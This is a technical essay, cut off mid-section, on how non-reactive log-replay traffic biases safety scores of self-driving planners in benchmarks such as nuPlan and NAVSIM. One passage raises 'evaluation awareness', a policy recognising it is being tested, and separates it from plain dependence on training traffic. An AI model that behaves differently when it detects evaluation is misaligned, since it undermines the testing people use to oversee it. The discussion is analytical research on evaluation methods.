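# Non-reactive traffic in log-replay tests of self-driving cars: biased safety scores and whether a driving policy could recognise the test

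## How log replay tests a driving system

Log replay tests self-driving software in simulation, using the recording of a real drive. The new software controls the vehicle that made the recording, while the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians keep to their recorded paths and timing whatever the software does, which is why researchers also call the method non-reactive simulation. Suo, Wong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *MIXSIM* that the self-driving industry largely relied on non-reactive replay, and a survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists replay as an option in research simulators such as Waymax, nuPlan, Nocturne and MetaDrive.

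The weakness of log replay is that replayed drivers, unlike real ones, do not react to other cars. If the new software brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind does not slow down in response.

The tested car, which papers usually call the "ego vehicle", is the vehicle that the software under test drives. Background agents are all the other road users in the scene. The planner is the part of the software that decides how to drive, and it is called the policy if machine learning produced it.

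### From a drive to a scene

nuPlan, a public dataset and benchmark for planners, is a good example of how a drive becomes a test. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of driving by humans in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, in cars that carried five lidars (laser scanners) and eight cameras. Software then labels the recording in three passes. A neural network finds objects in the laser data and draws a box around each one. A tracker links the boxes from moment to moment, so that each object gets a continuous track. A second network then corrects the position, heading, size and speed along each track. All of this happens after the drive, so the tracker can use later frames to settle what an earlier frame left unclear, which no system on a moving car can do.

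The software infers the state of each lane's traffic light from how cars move. It marks the light as green if cars are moving from that lane through the intersection, and as red if they are slowing or standing in front of it.

The resulting log consists of a map and a table of each object's position at each moment, including the recording vehicle's. The log contains no information about why drivers acted as they did, so a driver who slowed down to let the recording vehicle merge appears only as a car that slowed down.

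### One step of the simulation

nuPlan runs scenes of 15 seconds at 10 steps per second, so 150 steps per scene. The tested car starts where the recording vehicle was. At each step the planner receives a route and the last two seconds of observations, and returns a planned path for the next eight seconds. A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow that path, and a simplified vehicle model moves the car forward by a tenth of a second. The background agents move too, and the planner gets its next observation.

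In symbols, let $x_t$ be the state of the tested car at step $t$ (its position, heading and speed), $z_t^k$ the state of background agent $k$, and $s_t$ the whole scene, tested car included. A hat marks a value from the log. With $\pi$ for the policy and $f$ for the controller and vehicle model, and leaving out the two seconds of history, the tested car moves by

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

In log replay, a background agent moves by

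$$z_{t+1}^k = \hat{z}_{t+1}^k.$$

The right-hand side is a number from a table, and $x_t$ appears nowhere in it. In reactive traffic the rule is instead

$$z_{t+1}^k = g(z_t^k, s_t),$$

where $s_t$ contains the tested car's actual position, so the agent's next move can depend on it. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*, use a probabilistic version, in which the simulator draws the agent's next state from a distribution, because a real driver in a given situation might do any of several things.

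The realism of the replay then depends on the deviation, the distance between $x_t$ and the recorded $\hat{x}_t$. At zero deviation, the tested car is exactly where the original car was, so the background agents' behaviour makes sense. As the deviation grows, the agents still move as if the car were at its recorded position. Bergamini and colleagues call this "simulation drift", and note that even slight braking can end in an unrealistic collision with the car behind.

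### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The procedure above is a closed-loop test because the software's actions move the tested car and so change the software's next inputs. In an open-loop test, the tested car also follows the log, so $x_{t+1} = \hat{x}_{t+1}$. The planner still produces a plan at each step, but the car does not carry it out. The test scores the plan, usually by its distance from the path the human took.

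The two kinds of test can give very different scores. In nuPlan's own baseline experiments, UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop with replayed traffic. A simple rule-based planner scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference mainly to the fact that an open-loop test scores a policy only in situations that the human driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in the situations that its own actions produce. A policy that drifts a little at every step looks fine in open loop because the log puts the car back on course each time.

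Some newer open-loop scores track closed-loop results better than plain distance does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall score on NAVSIM, which grades single plans, and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The comparison covered only eight methods, and some of them ranked in a different order on the two benchmarks.

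Closed-loop log replay is only partly closed-loop. The tested car's actions change its own motion, but the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever it does. The literature therefore uses "open-loop" and "closed-loop" loosely. Suo and colleagues, for example, call the industry's replay tests "open-loop" and describe them as tests in which the tested car cannot carry out its actions.

### Boxes or camera images

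Simulators also differ in what they feed to the software. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes object-level simulators, which update positions and bounding boxes directly, from sensor-level simulators, which render camera, lidar or radar data. Object-level simulation cannot test whether the software recognises a pedestrian in an image, but it is fast. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports less than a millisecond per step on a single graphics processor, for scenes with up to 128 objects.

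Software that drives directly from camera images needs sensor-level simulation, which renders those images. Rendering takes a lot of computation and introduces errors. *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner fixed and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicles, and the test outcomes changed.

A simulator can produce realistic images without realistic traffic. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), for example, describes a test setup in which one component generates the camera images and a separate service handles the traffic. Cars in a photorealistic simulator may not react to the tested car at all, while even a simulator that draws cars as plain rectangles can make them brake for it.

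### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual way to make background cars react is a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ between them:

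$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - F - B), \qquad F = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad B = (s^*/s)^2,$$

where the driver's desired gap is

$$s^* = s_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road. The car accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as it nears its desired speed $v_0$, and the exponent $\delta$ sets how late it eases off. The last term represents braking, which depends on how the driver's desired gap $s^*$ compares with the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance at standstill $s_0$, a distance that grows with speed (the time headway $T$ multiplied by $v$), and an extra margin for closing in on a slower car. This margin depends on the comfortable braking rate $b$.

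Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list the values they used for an IDM planner in nuPlan: $s_0$ = 1 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 3 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. With these values, a car travelling at its desired speed of 10 m/s, 16 m behind another car at the same speed, has a wanted gap of 16 m and brakes gently at 1 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at 5 m/s instead, the wanted gap rises to about 30 m and the braking to about 3.6 m/s².

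An IDM car will brake for a tested car that slows down in front of it, which deals with the most glaring fault of replay. But the formula accounts for only one other vehicle, the one ahead, so a car in the next lane has no effect, even when it is clearly about to move over. Treiber and his co-authors built it as a single-lane model and deliberately left out lane changes. In nuPlan, the simulator selects the car ahead only from objects that lie on, or could cross, the agent's own path. When a merging car does cross that path, the gap $s$ shrinks suddenly, and the agent brakes hard because the brake term divides by $s$ squared. This fits the finding by Hagedorn and colleagues that IDM cars ignore an attempted lane change, or brake too hard when the other car merges anyway.

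### nuPlan's two closed-loop modes and its score

nuPlan offers closed-loop tests in both kinds of traffic. In the non-reactive mode, all background agents replay the log. In the reactive mode, IDM drives the other vehicles along the centre lines of their lanes, starting from their recorded positions and speeds. Pedestrians and cyclists replay the log even in the reactive mode, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model well. "Reactive" in a nuPlan result therefore means reactive cars only.

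Both modes use the same closed-loop score. Four of its components are multipliers, which can cut the score of a scene to half or to zero, and four enter a weighted average. The documentation of nuplan-devkit, the benchmark's software, gives the thresholds:

| Component | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | multiplier | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 after hitting one object, such as a cone |
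| Drivable area | multiplier | 0 if a corner of the car is more than 0.3 m outside it |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 0.5 after more than 2 m against the traffic within a second; 0 after more than 6 m |
| Making progress | multiplier | 0 below 20% of the human driver's progress |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
| Progress along the route | weight 5 | share of the human driver's progress, at most 1 |
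| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls with the size and duration of speeding |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

A scene's score is the weighted average multiplied by all the multipliers. The planner's result is the mean score over all scenes, which most papers report on a scale from 0 to 100. A car that covers 80% of the human's distance and does everything else perfectly scores about 94. That score drops to 62.5 if the car also comes within 0.95 seconds of a collision once, and to 0 if it drives into another car.

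The score counts only at-fault collisions. The tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or has a side collision while it is between lanes or in an intersection. It is not at fault when another car hits it from behind. Dauner and colleagues say the score is limited this way because the background agents are mostly non-reactive. The designers therefore knew that replay produces false crashes and wrote the scoring rules to account for them.

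### Why engineers keep using replay

One advantage of replay is that it takes little computation. The simulator moves each background agent by looking up a row in a table. By comparison, the traffic model of Bergamini and colleagues, a neural network that learned from recorded driving, needed about 400 milliseconds per frame on a graphics processor in 2021. At that rate, a 150-step scene would take about a minute. Newer models are faster, but probably still slower than a table lookup.

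Log replay is also repeatable, so two versions of the software can face exactly the same traffic, which never happens on a real road. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) argue for reactive traffic in training but still test with replay, because a bad result in reactive traffic could come from either the driving policy or the traffic model, and replay removes the traffic model. That is a fair point, though replay replaces the traffic model's unknown error with a known one, since replayed traffic doesn't react to the car being tested.

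Replay is exactly realistic as long as the tested car follows the log. Bergamini and colleagues measured how far simulated agents strayed from their recorded positions when the tested car kept to its recorded path. Replay had zero error at every horizon up to five seconds because it copies the recorded positions, while their best learned model was 2.99 metres off after five seconds. They then placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. Their best model avoided a crash in 97% of scenes, and replay in none.

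### Three claims that need separate evidence

The missing reactions could cause trouble in three ways, and it is tempting to slide from one to the next.

One claim is that replay biases safety scores, so that a planner scores higher or lower than it would among drivers who react. This claim concerns the simulator and the scoring rules, so it can be true of any planner, including a fixed formula like IDM that involves no learning.

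Another claim is that policies come to depend on the traffic they trained in. Yadav and Meisen describe how a car could learn to wait passively for a gap that the recording guarantees, when it should learn to negotiate for one. Biased scores aren't evidence of this dependence, because replay can also misjudge a policy that never trained on replayed traffic.

The strongest claim is that a policy recognises the test, meaning that it internally distinguishes a simulation from a real road, perhaps because the other cars don't react. Language model researchers call this evaluation awareness. A policy's dependence on its training traffic is not evidence of evaluation awareness. The car that learned to wait for its guaranteed gap will also wait on a real road, and it gets into difficulty there because it treats the two situations as the same.

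## How fixed paths distort safety scores

Replay can bias a safety score in either direction. A replayed car may hit the tested car where a real driver would have braked, which produces a false alarm. Replayed cars may also make way for the tested car, as they did for the recorded driver, even though real drivers would have kept going, so the test misses a danger.

### A false alarm

Two cars travel in the same lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 metres apart, with the tested car in front. In the recording, the human driver of the front car kept that speed. The software being tested instead brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds, perhaps because a pedestrian is standing close to the kerb.

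After three seconds the tested car has slowed to 6 m/s and covered 31.5 metres, while the follower has kept to its recorded speed and covered 45 metres. The gap has shrunk from 20 metres to 6.5 and is closing at 9 m/s, so the follower hits the tested car about 3.7 seconds after the braking began, at a speed difference of 32 km/h.

A real driver would brake too. Suppose the driver behind copies the braking exactly, but one second late. The closing speed rises to 3 m/s over the first second, stays there for two seconds, and falls back to zero over the fourth. The gap shrinks by 1.5 + 6 + 1.5 = 9 metres, leaving 11 metres between the cars.

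More generally, a driver who copies the braking after a delay $\tau$ loses $\tau \Delta v$ of the gap, where $\Delta v$ is how much the car ahead slows down. In this example, the gap shrinks by 9 metres for each second of delay, so the cars would touch only if the driver behind took more than 2.2 seconds to respond.

### A missed danger

Now suppose the tested car has to cross a main road at an intersection without traffic lights. Another car is 48 metres from the point where their paths cross and is approaching at 12 m/s. If it holds its speed, it will reach that point in 4 seconds.

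In the recording, the approaching car reached the crossing point later, after 6.5 seconds. The recorded driver had already edged forward, and the approaching driver slowed at 2 m/s² for three seconds to let them go. The approaching car covered 27 metres while slowing and the remaining 21 metres at 6 m/s.

The new software instead hangs back, which gives the approaching driver no reason to slow down, and then pulls out late, so the tested car occupies the crossing point from 3.5 to 5 seconds. In the replay, the other car slows down anyway and comes through 1.5 seconds after the tested car has left. The cars don't collide, and the gap is wide enough to pass nuPlan's time-to-collision check.

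On a real road, a driver who had seen no reason to slow down would be 6 metres from the crossing point at 3.5 seconds, still travelling at 12 m/s. Stopping in that distance takes 12 m/s² of braking, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. A driver who noticed the tested car moving and began to brake at 3 seconds would need 6 m/s² to avoid it, and one who began at 2.5 seconds would need about 3.8 m/s². The real outcome could therefore range from firm braking to a crash, depending on how alert the other driver is, but the replay shows the same smooth crossing in every case.

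### Which manoeuvres cause which error

The false alarm follows a simple rule. Let $g(t)$ be the recorded gap between the recording vehicle and the car behind it, and $d(t)$ the distance by which the tested car has fallen behind its recorded position. The gap in the replay is

$$g(t) - d(t),$$

and the cars collide as soon as $d(t)$ reaches $g(t)$. In the braking example that happens when the tested car is 20 metres behind the place where the human driver would have been.

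Longer scenes make the error worse because the tested car has more time to fall behind the recorded driver's position. A car that drives slower than the recorded driver by a constant $u$ falls behind by $ut$, and a car that brakes steadily at a rate $a$ falls behind by $\frac{1}{2}at^2$. If the replayed car behind starts 20 metres back, driving about 1.3 m/s slower than the human is enough to get hit in a 15-second nuPlan scene. At 15 m/s, that is about 9% slower, well within the range of sensible driving. In a 4-second scene, the tested car would have to be 5 m/s slower.

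There is no such formula for missed dangers, because they depend on why the recorded drivers acted as they did, and the log doesn't contain their reasons. But missed dangers should also become more common as the deviation grows, because fewer of the recorded reactions still fit the tested car's position. *Collision evaluation for log-based simulations*, a 2025 US patent, states that when several road users are involved, the simulation may be realistic only until the tested car first departs from the log.

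| What the tested car does | What replayed traffic does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, or drives more slowly than the recorded driver | The car behind keeps its recorded speed | False alarm |
| Merges in front of a car that the recorded driver let pass | That car does not make room | False alarm, if a real driver would have made room |
| Goes first where the recorded driver waited | Cross traffic arrives without slowing | False alarm, if a real driver would have slowed |
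| Takes a gap that the recorded driver had negotiated | The gap opens on schedule | Missed danger |
| Cuts in so sharply that a real driver would swerve | The other car holds its line | Missed danger |
| Brakes for nothing, where the log has nobody close behind | Nothing happens | Missed danger |

Log replay can overstate one kind of failure and understate another in the same planner. When Bergamini and colleagues tested their planner with reactive traffic instead of replay, rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, but cases of excessive passiveness, such as waiting endlessly at an intersection, rose from 32 to 124.

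### Discarding collisions that are not the tested car's fault

The easiest fix is to keep the replay and change the scoring. The clearest example is *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for software that drives from camera and lidar data. The software receives one real moment from a drive and produces a four-second plan. The tested car then follows that plan to the end while everyone else replays the log. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues assume that the tested car and the other road users do not influence each other over so short a time. Four seconds also leaves little room for the deviation to grow.

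NAVSIM then ignores collisions that replay may have manufactured. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give it much the same at-fault rules and penalties as nuPlan has. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, who adapted them for a benchmark of their own, list the order and the thresholds. Each contact falls under the first case that fits:

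1. The tested car is standing still (at most 0.05 m/s): not at fault.
2. The other party is standing still: at fault.
3. The other party is behind the tested car, more than 150° from its heading as seen from the rear axle: not at fault.
4. The front edge of the tested car touches the other party: at fault.
5. The contact is from the side: at fault only if the tested car is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

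In the braking example, the follower is directly behind the tested car, so NAVSIM discards the collision. The time-to-collision check also skips objects behind the tested car. The car still loses points for progress, because it covers 37.5 metres in four seconds, while a car that held its speed would have covered 60. If 60 metres counts as full progress and the braking stays within the comfort limits, the scene scores about 84 out of 100.

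That score seems fair if a pedestrian really was about to step out, but the tested car also scores 84 if it braked for a shadow. Engineers call this phantom braking, and it's a real fault on a busy road because some of the drivers behind will be too close or looking at their phones. The rule that removes the false alarm also hides this fault from the score. It does the same for a car that stops in the middle of an intersection, because a stationary car isn't penalised when something hits it.

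Dauner and colleagues acknowledge in their main paper that the scene behind the vehicle matters little in NAVSIM, because being hit from behind does not count as the vehicle's fault. They suspect that this rule affects the results. A policy that used only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while two policies with cameras all round the car scored 83.4 and 84.0, and one that added lidar scored 84.0. They did not test this explanation, and looking backwards may not be very useful over four seconds. Still, developers have little reason to make a car look behind it if the benchmark never penalises the car for what comes from behind.

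Theodoridis and colleagues tightened some of the scoring rules. In their version, a moving car that brushes a pedestrian or cyclist with its side is always at fault, a reversing car is no longer exempt from blame for rear-end collisions, and a car that hits a static object loses the full score instead of half. They kept the exemption for a car that is hit from behind while driving forwards, so the score still doesn't penalise phantom braking.

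Another limit, whatever the thresholds, is that the rules can only delete collisions, so they can only raise a score. They cannot reveal the missed danger in the crossing-car example because there is no collision to judge. Some false alarms also remain. Suppose the tested car merges and a replayed car that would have made room drives into its side instead. The rules blame the tested car because it is in two lanes at that moment.

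NAVSIM's second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), replaces the replayed vehicles with IDM traffic, although pedestrians still follow the log. It also adds a second exemption, under which the score ignores a violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for labelling errors or for sensible behaviour, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

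Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that excusing a planner's failures when the human driver also fails can fail badly as a scoring rule. In the software versions they tested, which followed the project's documentation, a numerical fault in the simulator threw both the tested car's path and the human's path kilometres off the road. Because the scorer now counted the human as failing too, it ignored almost all of the planner's failures. A dummy planner that drove straight ahead and ignored all other road users scored 79.6, while the human's recorded driving scored 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the dummy's score fell to 13.3 and the human's rose to 88.9.

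The fault was in the numerical code, not in how the traffic behaved. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing the faulty solver was enough to put the dummy planner last again, even with the excuse still applied. The episode is also relevant to at-fault rules, because both kinds of excuse depend on an assumption about what caused a failure. Where that assumption is wrong, the score leaves out real failures.

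### Re-running the scene with a driver who reacts

Companies that test on public roads face the same problem when they study takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control because something looks wrong. Engineers want to know what would have happened without the takeover and whether it was necessary. They use the log to simulate the software driving on from the moment the human stepped in, which is called counterfactual simulation or re-simulation.

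*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure used by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The simulated car starts with the position, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover, and runs the same software version that was on board. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. It treats an overlap as only a potential collision, for the reason shown in the braking example. In the paper's similar example, the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the safety driver took over and kept going, so the car behind never had to brake.

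When the simulated car overlaps another road user, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. Waymo calibrated the model's response time and its braking and steering limits on real crashes and near-crashes, and uses different versions for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If the two still touch, analysts count the event as a simulated contact and grade its severity.

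The results covered 6.1 million miles with a safety driver around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and 2020. Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to a simulated contact. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists such re-simulation among the company's methods for deciding whether its software is ready. Waymo also uses it to estimate collision rates, which it compares with those of human drivers.

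This handles false alarms much better than an at-fault rule, because Waymo keeps the rear-end collision and checks whether a plausible driver would have avoided it. However, the published figures come from models that give a single response to each situation. In the braking example, a model with a one-second delay avoids the crash but one with a 2.5-second delay doesn't, and real traffic includes both kinds of driver. Schwall and colleagues note that probabilistic models could capture this range, but say they chose the simpler kind for transparency.

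The other weakness is that Waymo applies the human model only after the replay has produced an overlap. If a crossing car slowed for the safety driver, it also slows in the replay, so there is no overlap and Waymo records the takeover as harmless. Such cases are probably uncommon, because Waymo simulates only a few seconds after each takeover and the deviation stays small, but it is impossible to tell from the published counts how uncommon they are.

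The procedure in *Collision evaluation for log-based simulations* follows the same order. Engineers first run a plain replay, and the software passes if there is no collision or near collision. Otherwise, they rerun the scene with the road user involved replaced by a model that can respond. They may repeat this for up to, say, five road users before a person reviews the case.

The inventors considered replacing all recorded road users with model agents from the start, but gave two reasons against it. Model agents have unnaturally crisp outlines, which can hide faults in the software's perception. Recorded behaviour is also closer to reality than modelled behaviour, since a model may make an aggressive driver polite.

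The patent also describes a way to test for phantom braking. If the tested car brakes very hard, the engineers run the scene again with a responsive car right behind it. If it swerves partly out of its lane and back, they put a car in the space it used. This method finds a fault that NAVSIM's rules discard, and it works even when the road behind was empty in the log. It would still miss the crossing-car case, because pulling out at an ordinary pace is not unusual enough to trigger the second run. The patent describes what its owner could do and is not evidence that anyone does it routinely.

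*Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), from the toolmaker Applied Intuition, recommends another check: running re-simulation on parts of the log without a takeover and confirming that the simulated car stays close to the recorded one. This sensibly tests whether the simulator reproduces the software faithfully. It cannot show that other road users behave plausibly once the car leaves its recorded path, because the test passes only if the car stays close to that path.

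### Using replay to find other people's mistakes

Engineers at the delivery-robot and self-driving company Nuro argue that unresponsive traffic, despite the problems described so far, is useful for testing how well their software copes when someone else starts a conflict, for example by cutting in or ignoring a right of way (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025, *Fractional Collisions*). Test drives yield few such cases because safety drivers are defensive and defuse them early.

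Replay can create conflicts that didn't happen on the road. Suppose the test car had the right of way, but the safety driver took over and yielded, so the other car went first. In the re-simulation, the software proceeds because it has the right of way, and the replayed car still drives through. The other driver did nothing wrong on the road, because the test car had yielded, but in the simulation the same movement violates the test car's right of way, and the software has to respond to it.

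To judge how well it does, Roy-Singh and colleagues replace it with a modelled human. They run the conflict with many combinations of reaction time and braking, weight each outcome by how common that combination is, and add up the results. A conflict in which 8.5% of drivers would crash counts as 0.085 of a collision, hence "fractional collisions". In the braking example, the same method would amount to estimating the share of drivers who need more than 2.2 seconds to respond.

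A replay of about 250,000 miles contained 376 conflicts that other road users had started. In 13 of them, the modelled humans did better than the software. In one of these 13, a car cut in from the left at 35 mph. The software braked moderately and still had a minor collision, while 56% of the modelled humans would have avoided any contact.

The argument holds for this kind of comparison because the software and the modelled human face the same badly behaved car. It matters little that the car's behaviour is an artefact, provided that some real drivers behave like that. The argument would not justify reading the 376 conflicts as a rate. Roy-Singh and colleagues acknowledge that replay makes other road users seem unrealistically aggressive and that paths overlap more often in replay than on the road.

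Roy-Singh and colleagues treat conflicts that the software itself started differently, because the outcome depends on how the other driver reacts. In one case the software turned right into a gap and then stopped for no reason, and the replayed car behind did not slow down. In their model, a human driver had a 91.5% chance of avoiding the crash and an 8.5% chance of an injury-causing one. NAVSIM's rules would have discarded a rear-end hit like this, and a plain replay would have counted it as a full crash. Nuro's method counts it as a fraction of a crash, which seems the most reasonable of the three. The replayed car may also speed up at the wrong moment, which inflates the estimated risk. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate too many cases than miss one.

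Roy-Singh and colleagues' validation also gives a rough idea of how many false alarms come from leaving reactions out. They simulated 82 real events from an American study of everyday driving, 17 collisions and 65 near misses, with a responder who never brakes. This produced 34 collisions. The extra 17 all came from near misses, so about a quarter of the crashes that real drivers had avoided happened in the simulation. With the model of human reactions, the total was 17.15, almost exactly the real number. The model did much worse on a set of dashcam videos, where it predicted 79 collisions and there had been 131. They attribute this partly to the unusually high share of crashes in that set.

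### Is replay harder than reality?

An older defence of replay is that its errors make driving policies look less safe than they are. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) tested policies on recordings of a busy stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the other cars replaying their recorded paths. They wrote that this "likely makes the problem more difficult", because the other cars do not try to avoid collisions. If so, a policy that does well in replay should do at least as well on the road.

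The braking example supports their argument, but the crossing-car example does not. They account for the reactions to the tested car that replay leaves out, but overlook the reactions to the recorded driver that replay keeps. The crossing car does not react to the tested car, just as they say, but it still avoids hitting the tested car because it repeats what it did to accommodate the recorded driver.

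In a later Waymo study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) put Waymo's software into reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers each time. They too made the other driver unresponsive and called this generally conservative, but they first removed any evasive action that driver had taken in the real crash. The defence depends on this step, because otherwise the software could benefit from the other driver's evasive action.

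Under those conditions, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Another 8% ended about the same as in the original, all with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind. An ordinary log replay has no such step. The log does not mark the moments in which one driver made room for another, so it's hard to see how anyone could remove them all from thousands of hours of traffic.

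Even where replay is harder than real driving, it is harder for some planners than others. A planner that closely copies the recorded driver never has to deal with a following car that doesn't react to it, while a more cautious planner does in every scene where it slows down earlier than the human did. The test can rank the cautious planner below the imitator even if the cautious one is safer on the road, so calling the bias conservative doesn't help someone choosing between them.

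Henaff and colleagues' second reason for using replay has held up better. Testing a policy among realistic drivers requires realistic simulated drivers, and in 2019 the team had none. They could have written rules for the other cars by hand, but they thought such rules would fail to reflect the variety of human driving. IDM cars, which follow hand-written rules, do not take account of a neighbour's lane change, and this supports the team's view to some extent.

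## The same planners in different background traffic

If replay favours planners that copy the recorded driver, those planners should lose points once the other cars react, and planners that drive more independently should gain points. Researchers can check this by running each planner through the same scenes twice and changing only the traffic. nuPlan suits this test because its replay and IDM modes use the same scoring formula.

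### Replay against IDM

PDM-Closed and PlanTF suit this comparison. PDM-Closed, by Dauner and colleagues, follows fixed rules. It generates 15 candidate paths along its lane by combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets, and simulates each for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity. It then scores the candidates by rules similar to nuPlan's and drives the best one. PlanTF is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers.

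*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) lists both planners' scores on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed's score rises from 65.1 in replay to 75.2 with IDM traffic, while PlanTF's falls from 72.7 to 61.7. PlanTF therefore leads by 7.6 points in replay but trails by 13.5 with IDM traffic, so a developer would prefer a different planner depending on which traffic the test used.

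The prediction holds for this pair, but the bias can raise or lower a score, so no fixed correction could turn replay scores into IDM scores. Scores changed less for other imitation-trained networks, perhaps because weaker imitators stray from the log in any traffic. UrbanDriver lost 2.5 points and RasterModel gained 2.7.

PDM-Closed's gain probably has several causes, the most obvious being that IDM cars brake for it and replayed cars don't. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the separate components of the score for SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes. On Test14-hard, SPDM's collision component rose from 93.4 in replay to 97.2 with IDM, and its time-to-collision component rose from 77.6 to 88.6, while its progress hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if replay produces false alarms. Distelzweig and colleagues also point out that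 constant velocity predicts IDM cars fairly well, so PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecasts of its neighbours suit the IDM mode.

The choice of scenes for Test14-hard may also explain some of PDM-Closed's gain. For each of 14 scene types, the set keeps the 20 scenes out of 100 in which PDM-Closed did worst. If those runs used replay, part of the later gain is regression to the mean, since scenes picked for a bad result tend to look better under any change of conditions. PDM-Closed shows no gain on Val14, a set of about 1,100 mostly easier scenes that weren't selected this way, where it scores 92.8 in replay and 92.1 with IDM. PlanTF still drops on Val14, from 84.3 to 77.0, so its loss is the more robust of the two results.

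### Why the recorded human loses points

The human driving that PlanTF imitates also scores lower with IDM traffic than in replay. Researchers often run the recorded human's path through the simulator as if a planner had produced it. On Val14, Dauner and colleagues found that this path scores 94 in replay and 80 with IDM. The replay score is below 100 partly because nuPlan's controller sometimes drifts off the path it should follow.

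Vasudevan and colleagues give 94 and 76 for the same set. Their 76 matches, to the second decimal, the figure that *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports for a different set, Test14-random, so their row of scores is probably for that set. Either way, the human's score falls by 14 to 18 points with no change in the driving.

The loss can only come from at-fault collisions and time to collision, the two components of the score that depend on other road users. The tested car follows the same path in both modes, so its progress, speed, comfort and position on the road are identical. To lose 14 points, the recorded human would need new at-fault collisions in about one scene in seven, new time-to-collision failures in almost half of the scenes, or a mixture of the two.

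Such collisions can happen because nuPlan's default IDM settings limit a car's acceleration to 1 m/s². When Vasudevan and colleagues searched for the settings that best reproduced the recorded traffic in each city, they found 1.5 m/s² for Pittsburgh and Las Vegas and 2 m/s² for Boston and Singapore. Suppose two cars are standing 5 metres apart at a red light in Boston, with the recording vehicle behind. In the log, the front car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the recording vehicle does the same one second later, so the gap grows. With IDM, the front car accelerates only half as hard. The tested car still follows the recorded path and hits the front car after about five and a half seconds, which counts as an at-fault collision.

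Here the tested car follows the recording and the traffic departs from it, the reverse of what happens in the rear-end collision in replay. The score of 80 is therefore a poor measure of how well the human drove, and PDM-Closed's 92 with IDM is not evidence that it drives better than people do.

PlanTF is somewhat different because it takes the other cars as input and can respond to them. But it learned its responses from human traffic, and IDM cars pull away, brake and merge differently from human drivers.

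### Thirteen planners among learned traffic

IDM also leaves out much of how drivers interact, so a planner's score could drop in IDM traffic because of IDM's limitations. In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan with SMART, a neural network that predicts how vehicles will move next. They trained it on recorded traffic from 150,000 nuPlan scenes. In the simulator, SMART makes a new prediction from the current scene every half second and always uses the most probable movement, which makes the runs repeatable. The scoring formula stayed the same, so a planner's SMART score is directly comparable with its IDM score.

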